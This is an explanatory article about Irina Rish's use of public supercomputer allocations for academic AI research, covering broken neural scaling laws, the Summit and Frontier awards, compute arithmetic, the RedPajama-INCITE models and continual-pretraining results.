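# Irina Rish on using public supercomputers for academic scaling and alignment research

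## Why Rish wants academics to train large models

Irina Rish is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and a core faculty member of Mila, the Quebec institute for artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that researchers outside industry should train large AI models on supercomputers that governments already pay for, and should release the results to everyone. She has acted on this argument by leading a project, with partners in several countries, that won 5.94 million hours of processor time for 2023 on Summit, a US Department of Energy supercomputer.

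Rish worked at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center from 1999 to 2019, on problems where machine learning and neuroscience overlap, and moved to Montréal in October 2019. The following summer she received a Canada Excellence Research Chair. It came with $34 million over seven years for work on AI that keeps learning and copes with unfamiliar tasks, according to Heinrich's *AI: a long and winding road*. Around 2020, as a small group of Mila students grew excited about very large models, Rish began organising workshops on neural scaling laws.

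*Compute* is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its compute, data or number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). *Alignment* means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend and in line with human values.

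### From scale to supercomputers

Rish starts from the claim that scale, more than ingenuity, produced the recent gains in AI. In the keynote *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*, Rish (2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had much the same architecture as its predecessor, GPT-2, and was also trained to predict the next piece of a text. But it was orders of magnitude larger and could do things that GPT-2 could not. Rish reads this as a case of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the pattern that general methods that take advantage of computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in.

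On smaller image datasets, convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual system, do better than vision transformers, which assume less about images, but vision transformers do better on very large ones. A university group with a few GPUs can therefore run a careful comparison and reach a conclusion that fails at the scale where people will use the method. Rish wants researchers to compare how methods improve as data and compute grow, instead of ranking them at one size. She calls scaling laws "investment tools" for this reason in the slides for a related talk, *Scaling Laws, Emergent Behaviors, and AI Democratization*.

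Training large models matters for safety because some behaviours change abruptly. Only larger versions of GPT-3 could add, and harder sums needed larger models. In "grokking", a model performs badly for a long stretch of training, then quickly reaches near-perfect accuracy. The suddenness of these changes is open to dispute, and Rish concedes that some reports of emergent behaviour depend on a debatable choice of metric. But if even some of the jumps are real, a safety test on a small model may poorly predict how a large one will behave.

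Rish's own example of misalignment comes from an early version of MAGMA, a model that answers questions about images. It was given a picture of an old woman crossing a road and asked whether one should help her. It answered no, because she was a burden to society. Training on human feedback can correct such answers, and Rish wants to know whether larger models need fewer corrections. To find out, researchers need a family of models of different sizes that they are free to retrain.

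Companies have most of the machines needed to build such a family. Rish recalls inviting Jared Kaplan, a physicist known for work on scaling laws who had just co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to join an application for time on Frontier, a public supercomputer with some 40,000 GPUs by her count. He politely declined because Anthropic had its own GPUs. Rish says that most academics at the time thought having "a few GPUs" was wonderful. She suspects that this shortage contributed, perhaps subconsciously, to many academics' hostility to research on scale.

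Rish's answer was to apply for time on the Department of Energy's machines, as physicists had long done. "So we did ask and we got it," she told the audience. Few university groups have the staff to use such a grant alone, so the plan depended on working with other universities and with non-profit groups that build open models. In the award announcement, which India Education Diary reprinted as *Université de Montréal's Professor bags a big U.S. prize honour*, Rish called the award a step towards "democratising artificial intelligence" and towards showing that universities and open-source communities can compete. Resources also came up in her episode of Michaël Trazzi's podcast, *The Inside View*, whose listing has chapters called "Where will Mila get its compute from?" and "With Great Compute Comes Great Responsibility".

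Rish's case for academic training also includes releasing the models. The team's project page, INCITE Project's *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*, says that publishing them lets outside researchers investigate their weaknesses as well as their strengths. Rish's slides add a political reason, which is to keep the most advanced AI from accumulating in a few large companies.

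Compute may not be what holds most researchers back. Nobody had directly studied the people a compute shortage was supposed to hurt, so Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed US AI researchers about the inputs and difficulties of their projects. The answers contradicted the popular view that compute is the main constraint. Another possible constraint is money for salaries. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, shares Rish's worry about companies' control of compute, but the publication Sources also reports that the pay gap between universities and leading laboratories has grown from two- or threefold to more than tenfold in a decade, which a supercomputer grant does not address. Rish's case is strongest for a narrower group of researchers, whose questions cannot be studied with small models at all.

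### What a scaling law can predict

How much a laboratory loses by working at small scale depends on the shape of the curve. The simplest scaling law is a power law:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + b\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, and $C$ is compute. The constant $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the rest is the reducible loss. If the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by about 21%, and halving it takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute.

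By the same arithmetic, an academic laboratory with a thousandth of a company's compute would have a reducible loss only about 1.4 times as high. If everything of interest changed smoothly with the loss, small models would be acceptable substitutes for large ones.

Many things of interest do not. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and it can only fall or only rise. It cannot represent double descent, in which performance gets worse for a while as scale increases and then improves again, nor the S-shaped curve of a model that suddenly learns arithmetic. To cover such cases Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a team that included Rish, took over a formula that astrophysicists use:

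$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1(x)\,B_2(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \bigl[\,1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\,\bigr]^{-c_i f_i}$$

Here $y$ is the measured quantity, such as an error rate, and $x$ is the amount of compute, data, parameters or training steps. The constant $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches, $b$ shifts the whole curve up or down, and $c_0$ is the initial slope. Each factor $B_i$ adds one "break", a bend between two nearly straight stretches on the logarithmic plot. The slope changes by $c_i$ at $x = d_i$, and a smaller $f_i$ makes the bend sharper.

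With a single break, $x/d_1$ is close to zero well below $d_1$, so the factor $B_1$ is close to 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary power law. Well above $d_1$, the factor behaves like $(x/d_1)^{-c_1}$, so the exponent becomes $c_0 + c_1$. With $c_0 = 0.05$ and $c_1 = 0.45$, a tenfold increase in $x$ leaves 89% of the reducible error before the break and 32% after it. If $c_1$ is negative enough, the curve turns upwards, as in double descent.

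The formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, as its inventors point out, so a good fit is no evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues instead tested its predictions by fitting it to the smaller-scale points of each curve and measuring how far it missed the larger-scale ones. On a published benchmark, they compared it with four earlier formulas. The broken law gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69.44% of the image-classification tasks (50 of 72) and 75% of the language tasks (15 of 20). The runners-up were most accurate on 13.89% of the image tasks and 10% of the language tasks.

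On several tasks from Caltech101, a set of labelled pictures, the plain power law predicted better than the broken law, and on one its error was less than half the broken law's. Caballero and colleagues suspect that in such cases the largest fitted point was close to a break or before it, leaving too few points for the fitting procedure to distinguish a real bend from noise.

That suspicion leads to the limit that matters most for safety. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no current method can extrapolate past another sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the largest model anyone has measured. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fitted points reached at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging infinitely many training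 runs, they still needed points up to about 415, because the data before a sharp break show almost no sign of it.

In the 2024 keynote, Rish called the broken law the "functional form to rule them all", but qualified this a moment later, saying that it can capture a sharp transition "if stars align". *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) groups the broken law with methods that produce a single best curve, and treats extrapolations from such curves as inherently uncertain. For a safety decision, the range of possible outcomes may matter more than the best guess.

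*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), which Rish also co-authored, introduces a successor to the formula that lets parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate vary together. A break now occurs where a weighted product of these quantities, rather than a single one, reaches a threshold, so adding data can shift the model size at which a behaviour changes. The unified law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Two established formulas were best on none, and the closest competitors were simplified versions of the unified law. As with the earlier formula, researchers can predict what happens beyond a break only if the fitted points come close enough to it.

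### Whose training runs?

Almost all the evidence for the broken law came from models that other groups had trained. Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues created the benchmark and supplied the rival formulas' scores. OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and GPT-4 provided the curves for some of the longest extrapolations, including one across a factor of more than 100,000, and Anthropic's research provided the curve for alignment by human feedback. The team ran the addition experiment itself. Each run took less than two hours on a single V100, the type of GPU in Summit, and each point averaged more than a thousand runs, so a point took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours or less, a very small fraction of the Summit award. The 2026 paper also uses other groups' data for its main comparisons, and it uses the team's own small networks to study limits.

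Research on scaling laws does not necessarily need much supercomputer time. Rish's group made its best-known contribution to the field mostly by analyzing other people's graphs, which counts against a simple version of her argument.

Outsiders who forecast from published results depend on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI reported GPT-3's results at eight model sizes. For some tasks, seven points were enough to predict the eighth, but for many others the results varied so much between runs that Caballero and colleagues would have needed considerably more points. Outsiders cannot order the missing runs or ask for measurements the company did not make. In their paper's ethics statement, Caballero and colleagues say that groups with less compute, including academia, may have less foresight about what larger models will do, and that the gap may widen. A group that trains its own series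 of models can choose which data points to collect. For example, *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see next, fits both laws, as baselines, to 47 checkpoints from models of up to 2 billion parameters and tests them on 33 checkpoints from models of 4 and 8 billion.

Some research also cannot be done with published scaling curves alone. In her talk at a safety meeting, *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, Rish (2023) distinguished between predicting a system from outside, by its scaling curve, and predicting it by watching it learn. In small arithmetic experiments, her group had found that strong oscillations in the loss early in training were associated with later grokking. Checking whether such a warning sign exists in large models requires access to the training run while it happens. Companies seldom give outsiders this access, which is arguably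 the best reason for academics to want their own computing allocation.

### The objection to larger open models

People who want AI development to slow down see a danger in the plan. If more groups train larger models, capabilities advance faster, and releasing the models gives those capabilities to anyone who can download them, including people who mean harm. Once copies of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) exist, nobody can withdraw it the way a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

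Caballero and colleagues raised part of this objection themselves, writing that a better scaling law might speed up capabilities more than safety. They countered that safety researchers could use the same law to predict how alignment methods scale and to foresee behaviours such as deception. The evidence that it could help foresee such behaviours is thin. The paper's safety-related curves track measures such as crowdworkers' ratings of helpfulness, the calibration of a model's confidence and resistance to manipulated images. Forecasting those successfully does not show that anyone could foresee deception, particularly if it appeared with a sharp break in the scaling curve.

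Rish said in the 2023 talk that research on safety and alignment "should be done together with developing capabilities", and that one need not come at the expense of the other. She described herself as a techno-optimist and took her motto, "caution without fear", from how the surviving civilisations proceed in *The Gentle Seduction*, a science-fiction story by Marc Stiegler. Other civilisations in the story perish because they rush ahead or because fear stifles them.

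In the keynote four months later, Rish linked this to the AI Optimist community around Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, which formed when calls to stop AI development were gaining influence with governments. Its members want people to be free to use AI and contribute to it without overly strict regulation. Rish acknowledged that completely uncontrolled development is also dangerous. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary of an earlier conversation, she argued against seeing AI as something to be controlled and regulated.

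The reply answers the charge that open research must neglect safety. It does not settle which test result would lead a team to hold back a release, who would decide, or what anyone could do if the decision proved wrong. The story of the civilisations illustrates two ways to fail but gives no way to tell which is closer. Openness also lets a safety researcher examine a model and lets somebody else train the safeguards out of it, and doing safety and capabilities work side by side does not remove that trade-off.

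Both the objection and the safety argument depend on how large the academic models are. Rish told the keynote audience that academia and open-source groups were trying to build "pretty good medium sized models" and to show what is possible at that scale. Releasing a model well behind the companies' best adds little to the world's capabilities, which greatly weakens the objection. The smaller scale also somewhat weakens the safety argument. If the worrying changes come with sharp breaks at the largest scales, Rish's own results imply that a series of medium-sized models will not reveal them. Such a series can show how alignment methods behave across the sizes it covers, and what happens inside a model during training.

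When asked at the end of the 2024 keynote how society should weigh spending a trillion dollars on a single model, Rish admitted that a company with enough money could always take an academic recipe and scale it up, and said, "I don't know how to successfully compete with OpenAI yet." She saw some hope in the trend towards smaller models trained on more data, and in the possibility that scaling curves would flatten until further spending was no longer worthwhile. In *AI & Scale*, which the Foresight Institute released in June 2025, Rish (2025) discussed the shift towards more efficient approaches. By then she had co-founded a company to develop efficient foundation models.

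## How the Summit allocation was won and what it was worth

Rish got her computing time from the US Department of Energy's INCITE programme (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which mainly serves physicists, chemists and engineers. INCITE allocates up to 60% of the available time on the supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. When Rish applied, most of the rest went to work on the department's own priorities, and the directors of the two computing centres kept a tenth to distribute themselves.

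### How INCITE chooses projects

INCITE holds one call for proposals a year. *2023 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (García, Riley and Bykov, 2022) lists a deadline of 17 June 2022 for new proposals, decisions in November and a start date of 1 January 2023. Researchers from any country may apply, whoever funds them. Under the following year's policies (INCITE, 2023), applicants outside the United States do not need an American partner. Companies may also apply, but they pay the full cost of using the machine if they want to keep their results private.

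The core of an INCITE proposal is a narrative of up to 15 pages, which must explain why the problem matters and why the applicants cannot do the work on a smaller or more accessible machine. A table of milestones gives the number of node-hours each planned result will take. A node-hour is one hour's use of one of the supercomputer's nodes. If the table is missing, INCITE does not send the proposal to reviewers.

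Panels of scientists judge each proposal's likely impact, method and team. AI proposals may also go to a separate data and AI panel, which reviewed 12% of all proposals in the previous round.

Staff at the computing centres check whether the code can use the machine efficiently. A program that runs well on ten nodes may waste most of its time on a thousand, because the processors have to wait for one another's results. Applicants therefore submit timings to show either that the same job finishes proportionately sooner on more nodes, or that the run time stays about the same when the job grows with the number of nodes. Those who have never used the machine can ask a centre's director for a small starter allocation to run these tests. A project must pass this check, but it will not win an award if the scientists rank it low.

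A committee of the centres' managers makes the final choice and often grants less time than a team requested. For 2023, teams submitted 97 proposals requesting more than 102 million node-hours on four machines, and the committee chose 56 projects, according to the Oak Ridge centre's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 56 projects* (OLCF, 2022). The 56 include renewals, so a newcomer's odds are hard to work out from these totals. Historically, a quarter to a third of new proposals have succeeded. In the 2022 round, people who had never led an INCITE project submitted 45 of the 106 new proposals and won 14 awards, a success rate of 31%, compared with 35% for new proposals overall.

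Awards last one to three years, though INCITE grants more than one year only in exceptional cases and reviews progress before each further year. Project leaders file quarterly reports, complete surveys and credit the programme in their publications. If a project falls far behind in using its time, the centre can give the unused hours to someone else. The machines' security rules also exclude personally identifiable information, which is hard to follow when training on text from the public web because it is full of names and addresses.

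Each project gets storage and a consultant, usually with a doctorate, who looks after four or five projects. García and colleagues value the average award at several million dollars. The award includes no cash, so a team has to pay its researchers from other funds.

### The proposal and its partners

Rish's team submitted "Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI" in June 2022. The award became public that November, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. INCITE's fact sheets for the 2023 awards (INCITE, 2024) list it as a new computer science project with 990,000 node-hours on Summit and no time on any other machine. The average Summit project in 2022 received 508,000 node-hours. Rish was the only winner based in Canada, according to the university's press release in India Education Diary.

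Six institutions backed the original proposal. The table lists them as given on the INCITE Project page, along with the people credited in the press release and by Biderman in *INCITE 2023 Award*.

| Partner | What it is | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Université de Montréal, with Mila | University and AI institute | Irina Rish (leader), Guillaume Dumas |
| EleutherAI | Grassroots research collective that releases open models | Stella Biderman (co-investigator), Quentin Anthony, Eric Hallahan |
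| Jülich Supercomputing Centre | German public research centre | Jenia Jitsev (co-investigator) |
| LAION | Non-profit group for open-source AI | Jenia Jitsev (founder), Christoph Schuhmann, Mehdi Cherti |
| Tokyo Institute of Technology | University | Rio Yokota |
| IBM Research | Company laboratory and Rish's former employer | Guillermo Cecchi |

Biderman also thanked Sergey Panitkin of Stability AI, a company that the project page does not list as a partner.

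The announcements credit people without specifying their planned roles. INCITE's reviewers look for teams that already understand very large machines, and a partner from a supercomputing centre presumably helped with this. The division of labour is clearer from the work that followed. Rish's own lab, CERC-AAI Lab, lists Quentin Anthony in its *Projects*, for instance, on the teams for the project's first language models, its continual-pretraining study and its image-and-text models.

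The company Ontocord.ai, the DS3Lab at ETH Zurich and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also joined as partners in 2023. Researchers from Ontocord, ETH Zurich and Stanford worked on the first language models, which the project trained that April and May. Two of the researchers, Dan Fu and Ce Zheng, also had posts at Together, an AI company. Less than five months into the award, Summit time was supporting a collaboration that was not in the original proposal. INCITE allows this because the project leader approves new users and divides the time among teams.

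### What the team promised

Most INCITE projects simulate a physical system whose equations scientists already know. Sanjiva Lele of Stanford received 1,000,000 Summit node-hours, almost the same as Rish, to compute how a heavy fluid and a light one mix when something accelerates them into each other. Other researchers can use the results as a reference for checking simpler models of turbulence. Z.J. Wang of the University of Kansas received 750,000 node-hours to compute the airflow over a NASA aircraft design. The amount of computing such projects need depends largely on the physics, because the grid has to be fine enough to capture the smallest eddies that matter.

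Rish's team proposed to vary the amount of computing and study the effect. It would first train transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and investigate their scaling laws. It would then extend the models beyond text and images and enable them to keep learning. Finally, it would apply them to healthcare and brain imaging and release them to the public.

The plan was unusually broad, running from scaling laws to brain scans. García and colleagues warned applicants against "umbrella" proposals, which bundle separate projects with no clear connection. This plan risked looking like one, although every part was to draw on the same family of models. The public summary is also less specific than many of the summaries listed alongside it. It gives no model sizes or data quantities, so an outsider cannot use it to judge whether the team delivered what it promised.

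The summary is even vaguer about alignment. The stated goal is to move AI from narrow to general ability "while ensuring AI Safety and alignment with human values", but none of the work the summary then describes is an alignment experiment. Any defense of the award as support for safety research therefore has to rely on what the team later did with it.

### Summit, Frontier and a second award

Rish's lab thanks Oak Ridge for time on Summit and its much faster successor, Frontier, and attributes both to the INCITE grant. Mila's profile *Irina Rish* and the abstract of a 2024 talk by Rish, published by UQAM, another Montréal university, also describe the INCITE project as running on both machines. The 2023 award, however, covered only Summit. Two papers from the project, *RedPajama* (2024) and *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), credit that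 award for time on Summit and do not mention Frontier.

At least some of the Frontier time came from a different programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), through which the Department of Energy supports work close to its own mission. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC 2024 2025 Factsheets* (2024) include an award of 710,000 Frontier node-hours for "Continually-Learning Foundation Models for Scientific Imaging". Jens Glaser of Oak Ridge, who is thanked in the continual-pretraining paper for help with Summit, led the project, and Rish was the only co-investigator. ALCC awards run from July to June, so this one began six months after the twelve-month Summit award ended.

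Part of the confusion probably comes from the lab's habit of using the same name for different awards. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025), a later Mila paper on continual pretraining, credits its Frontier time to an "ALCC 2024" award but gives that award the INCITE project's title. The ALCC award cannot explain all of the lab's statements, because in the 2024 abstract Rish credited INCITE time on Summit and Frontier for models that the lab was already presenting in December 2023, before the ALCC award started. Either the abstract is imprecise or the lab had earlier time on Frontier, perhaps through an INCITE renewal or a small allocation from the centre's director. Neither Rish's lab nor Mila gives a date or an amount for such time.

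The second award probably provided more computing. By the peak speeds INCITE gave applicants, a Frontier node is nearly four times as fast as a Summit node, so 710,000 Frontier node-hours equal about 2.7 million on Summit. These speeds are for the high-precision arithmetic used in simulations, so the ratio for AI training may differ. But the second award's purpose was narrower. The team was to adapt image models to neutron-scattering experiments and brain scans, and the published summary does not mention language models or alignment.

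### From node-hours to training runs

Each Summit node has six Nvidia V100 GPUs, so the 2023 award comes to

$$990{,}000 \times 6 = 5{,}940{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

The Summit allocation was enough to run 113 of the machine's 4,608 nodes continuously for a year, or all of them for about nine days.

A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. Multiplying by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the upper limit of the award:

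$$5.94\times10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 1.25\times10^{14} \approx 2.7\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

No training run reaches that peak speed, because GPUs spend part of their time fetching numbers from memory and exchanging results with one another. Large models lose more time this way because they do not fit on one GPU. If the team achieved 30% of the peak, the award provided about $8\times10^{23}$ FLOP. The 30% is an assumption, not a measurement from Summit.

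To convert this into models, engineers use a rule of thumb for the cost of training:

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

Here $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, including part of the work of relating distant words in a long text.

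A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, therefore needs

$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times 10^{12} = 4.2\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

At 30% of peak, one such run takes about 311,000 GPU-hours, or 52,000 node-hours, and the award could in principle pay for 19 of them. The result is very sensitive to the assumed speed:

| Share of peak speed | Compute from the award (FLOP) | Runs of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens |
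|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 × 10²³ | 6 |
| 20% | 5.3 × 10²³ | 13 |
| 30% (assumed) | 8.0 × 10²³ | 19 |
| 40% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 |

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute, and at 30% the team could not have finished two such runs. By the same rule, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about $3.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, so the whole award was enough for roughly two and a half GPT-3 training runs. In 2023, a university group could use that to train a series of medium-sized models, or to try once or twice to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained three years earlier.

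The practical number of runs is lower still. Waiting in the queue uses no node-hours, but it takes up calendar time, and a large job may wait a long time for hundreds of nodes to become free at once. If a job on 512 nodes crashes six hours after it last saved its progress, the team loses 3,072 node-hours, and Summit's ageing hardware and unusual software gave this team more trouble than most. Before a long run, researchers also have to adapt their code to the machine and test settings such as the learning rate on short runs. A scaling study also needs a series of smaller models. If crashes, preparation and smaller models took a quarter of the allocation, the remainder would cover 14 runs instead of 19, or only nine at 20% of peak speed.

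## What the project trained and found

Rish's team began by training two language models on Summit in April and May 2023. The models, called RedPajama-INCITE, had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The team aimed to reproduce LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had announced that February. Researchers could study LLaMA's parameters, but Meta had not released the training data and had described each part of it in about a paragraph.

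### An open copy of LLaMA

Researchers at Together and its partner institutions rebuilt the data from Meta's description and published a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. About 87% of it is web text, and the rest is computer code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. According to *RedPajama*, the team had to guess much of the recipe because Meta had not specified which snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, it used or how it filtered out poor pages. The team picked five snapshots, trained its own filter to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites, and set the threshold so that about as much text remained as in Meta's version. It later withdrew one collection of books because of copyright.

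The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 1.001 trillion tokens but stopped training the 3-billion-parameter model at 800 billion. CERC-AAI Lab states that both were trained on a trillion tokens, which is wrong for the smaller model.

The lab also says the smaller model has been the best of its size since its release. The published evidence compares it with two older models, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo. On HELM, a Stanford collection of tests, the RedPajama model averaged 40.6% over 16 tasks, against 37.7% for Pythia and 35.7% for GPT-Neo. But Pythia had trained on only 300 billion tokens and GPT-Neo on 420 billion, so the lead may come largely from longer training.

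The lab claims first place for the 7-billion-parameter model only after fine-tuning, which took place outside the project. The fine-tuners trained the base model further on large collections of language tasks with worked answers so that it would follow instructions. The second set of tests in the table is EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness.

| Model (about 7 billion parameters) | HELM average | LM Harness average |
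|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE, instruction-tuned | 49.2% | 68.6% |
| LLaMA | 47.2% | 68.8% |
| MPT | 44.4% | 71.0% |
| Falcon | 44.1% | 71.6% |
| RedPajama-INCITE, base | 43.1% | 68.8% |
| MPT, instruction-tuned | 39.3% | 72.0% |

The claim holds on HELM but not on the LM Harness, where the tuned model came sixth of eleven. The tuned model beat LLaMA on eight of the 16 HELM tasks, and its overall lead there depends entirely on two tests of ranking search results. Without those two, LLaMA averages 48.7% and the tuned model 48.3%.

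The apparent tie between LLaMA and the base model on the LM Harness is also doubtful. LLaMA's average includes a score of 52.5% on an easy science test, on which nine of the other ten models scored above 62%. Without that test, LLaMA leads by 2.4 points. The team seems to have come close to LLaMA without matching it.

Other models soon overtook both of these. The lab's own project list already names Falcon, MPT and Llama 2 as newer open models, and in 2024 Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as the larger RedPajama model used. The RedPajama datasets stayed useful for longer, and Apple's OpenELM, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Snowflake's Arctic all drew on them. Building the first dataset mostly meant downloading and filtering text, and Summit was used to show that a competitive model could be trained on it.

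### What the old hardware cost

Summit's CPUs are IBM Power9 chips, which use a different instruction set from the Intel and AMD chips in most servers. PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, had stopped officially supporting Power9 at version 1.9. Team members had to compile newer versions from source and put together their own set of training software for Summit before they could start.

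The V100 GPUs caused a numerical problem. To save memory and time, engineers train large models mostly with 16-bit numbers, and a 16-bit format divides its bits between range and precision. Newer GPUs support bf16, which can represent numbers as small as about $10^{-38}$. The V100 supports only fp16, whose smallest positive value is about $6\times10^{-8}$. Many of the gradients (the quantities that determine how each parameter should change) are smaller than that, so the hardware rounds them to zero and the model learns nothing from them.

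The usual remedy is loss scaling. The program multiplies the loss by a large factor, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor, then divides the gradients by it in a more precise format before updating the parameters. With a factor of 1,024, a gradient of $10^{-8}$ becomes about $10^{-5}$, which fp16 can hold. If the factor is too large, other values exceed fp16's maximum of 65,504 and the step fails. Even with scaling, the team had to use a learning rate of $1.6\times10^{-4}$ for the smaller model and $1.2\times10^{-4}$ for the larger, both lower than Meta's. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, so a lower one can leave a model less well trained after the same number of tokens.

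Slow connections between nodes limited the size of each job. The team divided the 7-billion-parameter model's layers into 12 consecutive stages and split each stage between two GPUs, so one copy of the model occupied 24 GPUs, or four nodes. It ran 128 copies in parallel on 512 nodes, or 3,072 GPUs. The 3-billion-parameter model needed half as many GPUs. At each step, the copies processed a total of about 4 million tokens, or about 31,000 each, and then pooled their results. The team found that using more GPUs would have required processing more tokens per step, which would have made the model learn less well.

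The RedPajama researchers suspect that fp16 and the guesses about the data both contributed to the gap to LLaMA at 7 billion parameters. They don't report training a model on the same data with newer GPUs, which could have separated the two causes. They used a handful of nodes with Nvidia's newer H100 GPUs for their later experiments on filtering web text, which involved models of up to 1.6 billion parameters.

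### Updating a model without starting again

The project's most useful scientific result concerns continual pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new data. Developers who collect new data have usually trained a new model from scratch on the old and new data together. An existing model trained only on the new data tends either to hardly adapt to it or to lose what it learned from the old data.

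Both problems are linked to the learning rate. Training normally starts with a short warm-up to a high rate, which then falls along a cosine curve:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-t_0}{t_{\text{end}}-t_0}\right)\right]$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $t_0$ is the step when the warm-up ends, and $t_{\text{end}}$ is the last step. In these experiments $\eta_{\max}$ was usually $3\times10^{-4}$ and $\eta_{\min}$ a tenth of that. By the end of training, the learning rate is therefore too low for the model to change much.

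The method in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* has three steps:

1. Raise the learning rate again, from the minimum to the original maximum, over the first 1% of the new training run.
2. Lower it along a new cosine curve, timed to reach the minimum when the new data run out.
3. Throughout the run, replay some of the old data. With 5% replay and a budget of 300 billion tokens, the model trains on 285 billion new tokens and 15 billion old ones, so replay adds no computing cost.

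The team tested this on models with 405 million and 9.6 billion parameters. Each had first trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English dataset from 2020. The new data were either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of the RedPajama data, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Only the smaller models trained on German. For the larger ones, which ran on 276 Summit nodes, the results were as follows (a lower loss is better):

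| Training data | Loss on Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 43.5% |
| SlimPajama only | 2.08 | 2.05 | 45.4% |
| Pile, then SlimPajama | 1.98 | 2.00 | 47.5% |
| Pile, then SlimPajama with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 47.7% |
| Both together, from scratch | 1.72 | 2.02 | 48.0% |

Without replay, the second round of training raised the loss on the Pile from 1.75 to 1.98. Replay removed most of that increase without measurably worsening performance on the new data. The updated model's final average loss was within 0.02 of the retrained model's.

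German was a harder test because the new data differed more from the old. Without replay, the small model's loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56. With 25% replay, that loss ended at 2.33, and the model's average loss over the two languages equalled that of a model retrained on all the data.

For someone who already has the Pile model, adding SlimPajama takes 300 billion tokens of training instead of 600 billion, which halves the compute. Adding German takes 200 billion instead of 500 billion, a 60% reduction. The reduction grows with each update. If a laboratory receives $n$ datasets of equal size $D$, one after another, retraining from scratch every time takes $D\,n(n+1)/2$ tokens in total, while continuing to train the existing model takes $D\,n$. With four datasets of 300 billion tokens, retraining takes 3 trillion tokens and continuing takes 1.2 trillion.

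The experiments did not establish whether the method keeps working over a long series of updates. The main ones covered one update, and the only longer sequence with general-purpose data used three samples of the same dataset and the smaller model. The team ran each experiment once, so it could not measure chance variation between runs. The German tests were mostly too hard for the small models, which scored near chance on all but one.

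The averages also hide a large difference on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers. The retrained model scored 37.8% and the updated one 28.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The team suspected that its training data were too limited, and pointed to another group that later applied the techniques without a drop in MMLU scores.

Raising the learning rate increased the loss even when the team kept training on the Pile, with no new data. The loss rose by as much as 0.1 at the original maximum rate and 0.2 at twice that rate, and it recovered slowly. The paper therefore proposes a schedule that holds the rate constant while new data arrive and lowers it only when someone wants a finished model. In small tests, this schedule did about as well as the cosine schedule.

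The Chinese company DeepSeek used related techniques in 2024 to train its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay. The paper cites this as an application of its own methods. Replay is an old idea in machine learning, and the study's contribution was to measure how little replay is enough at this scale.

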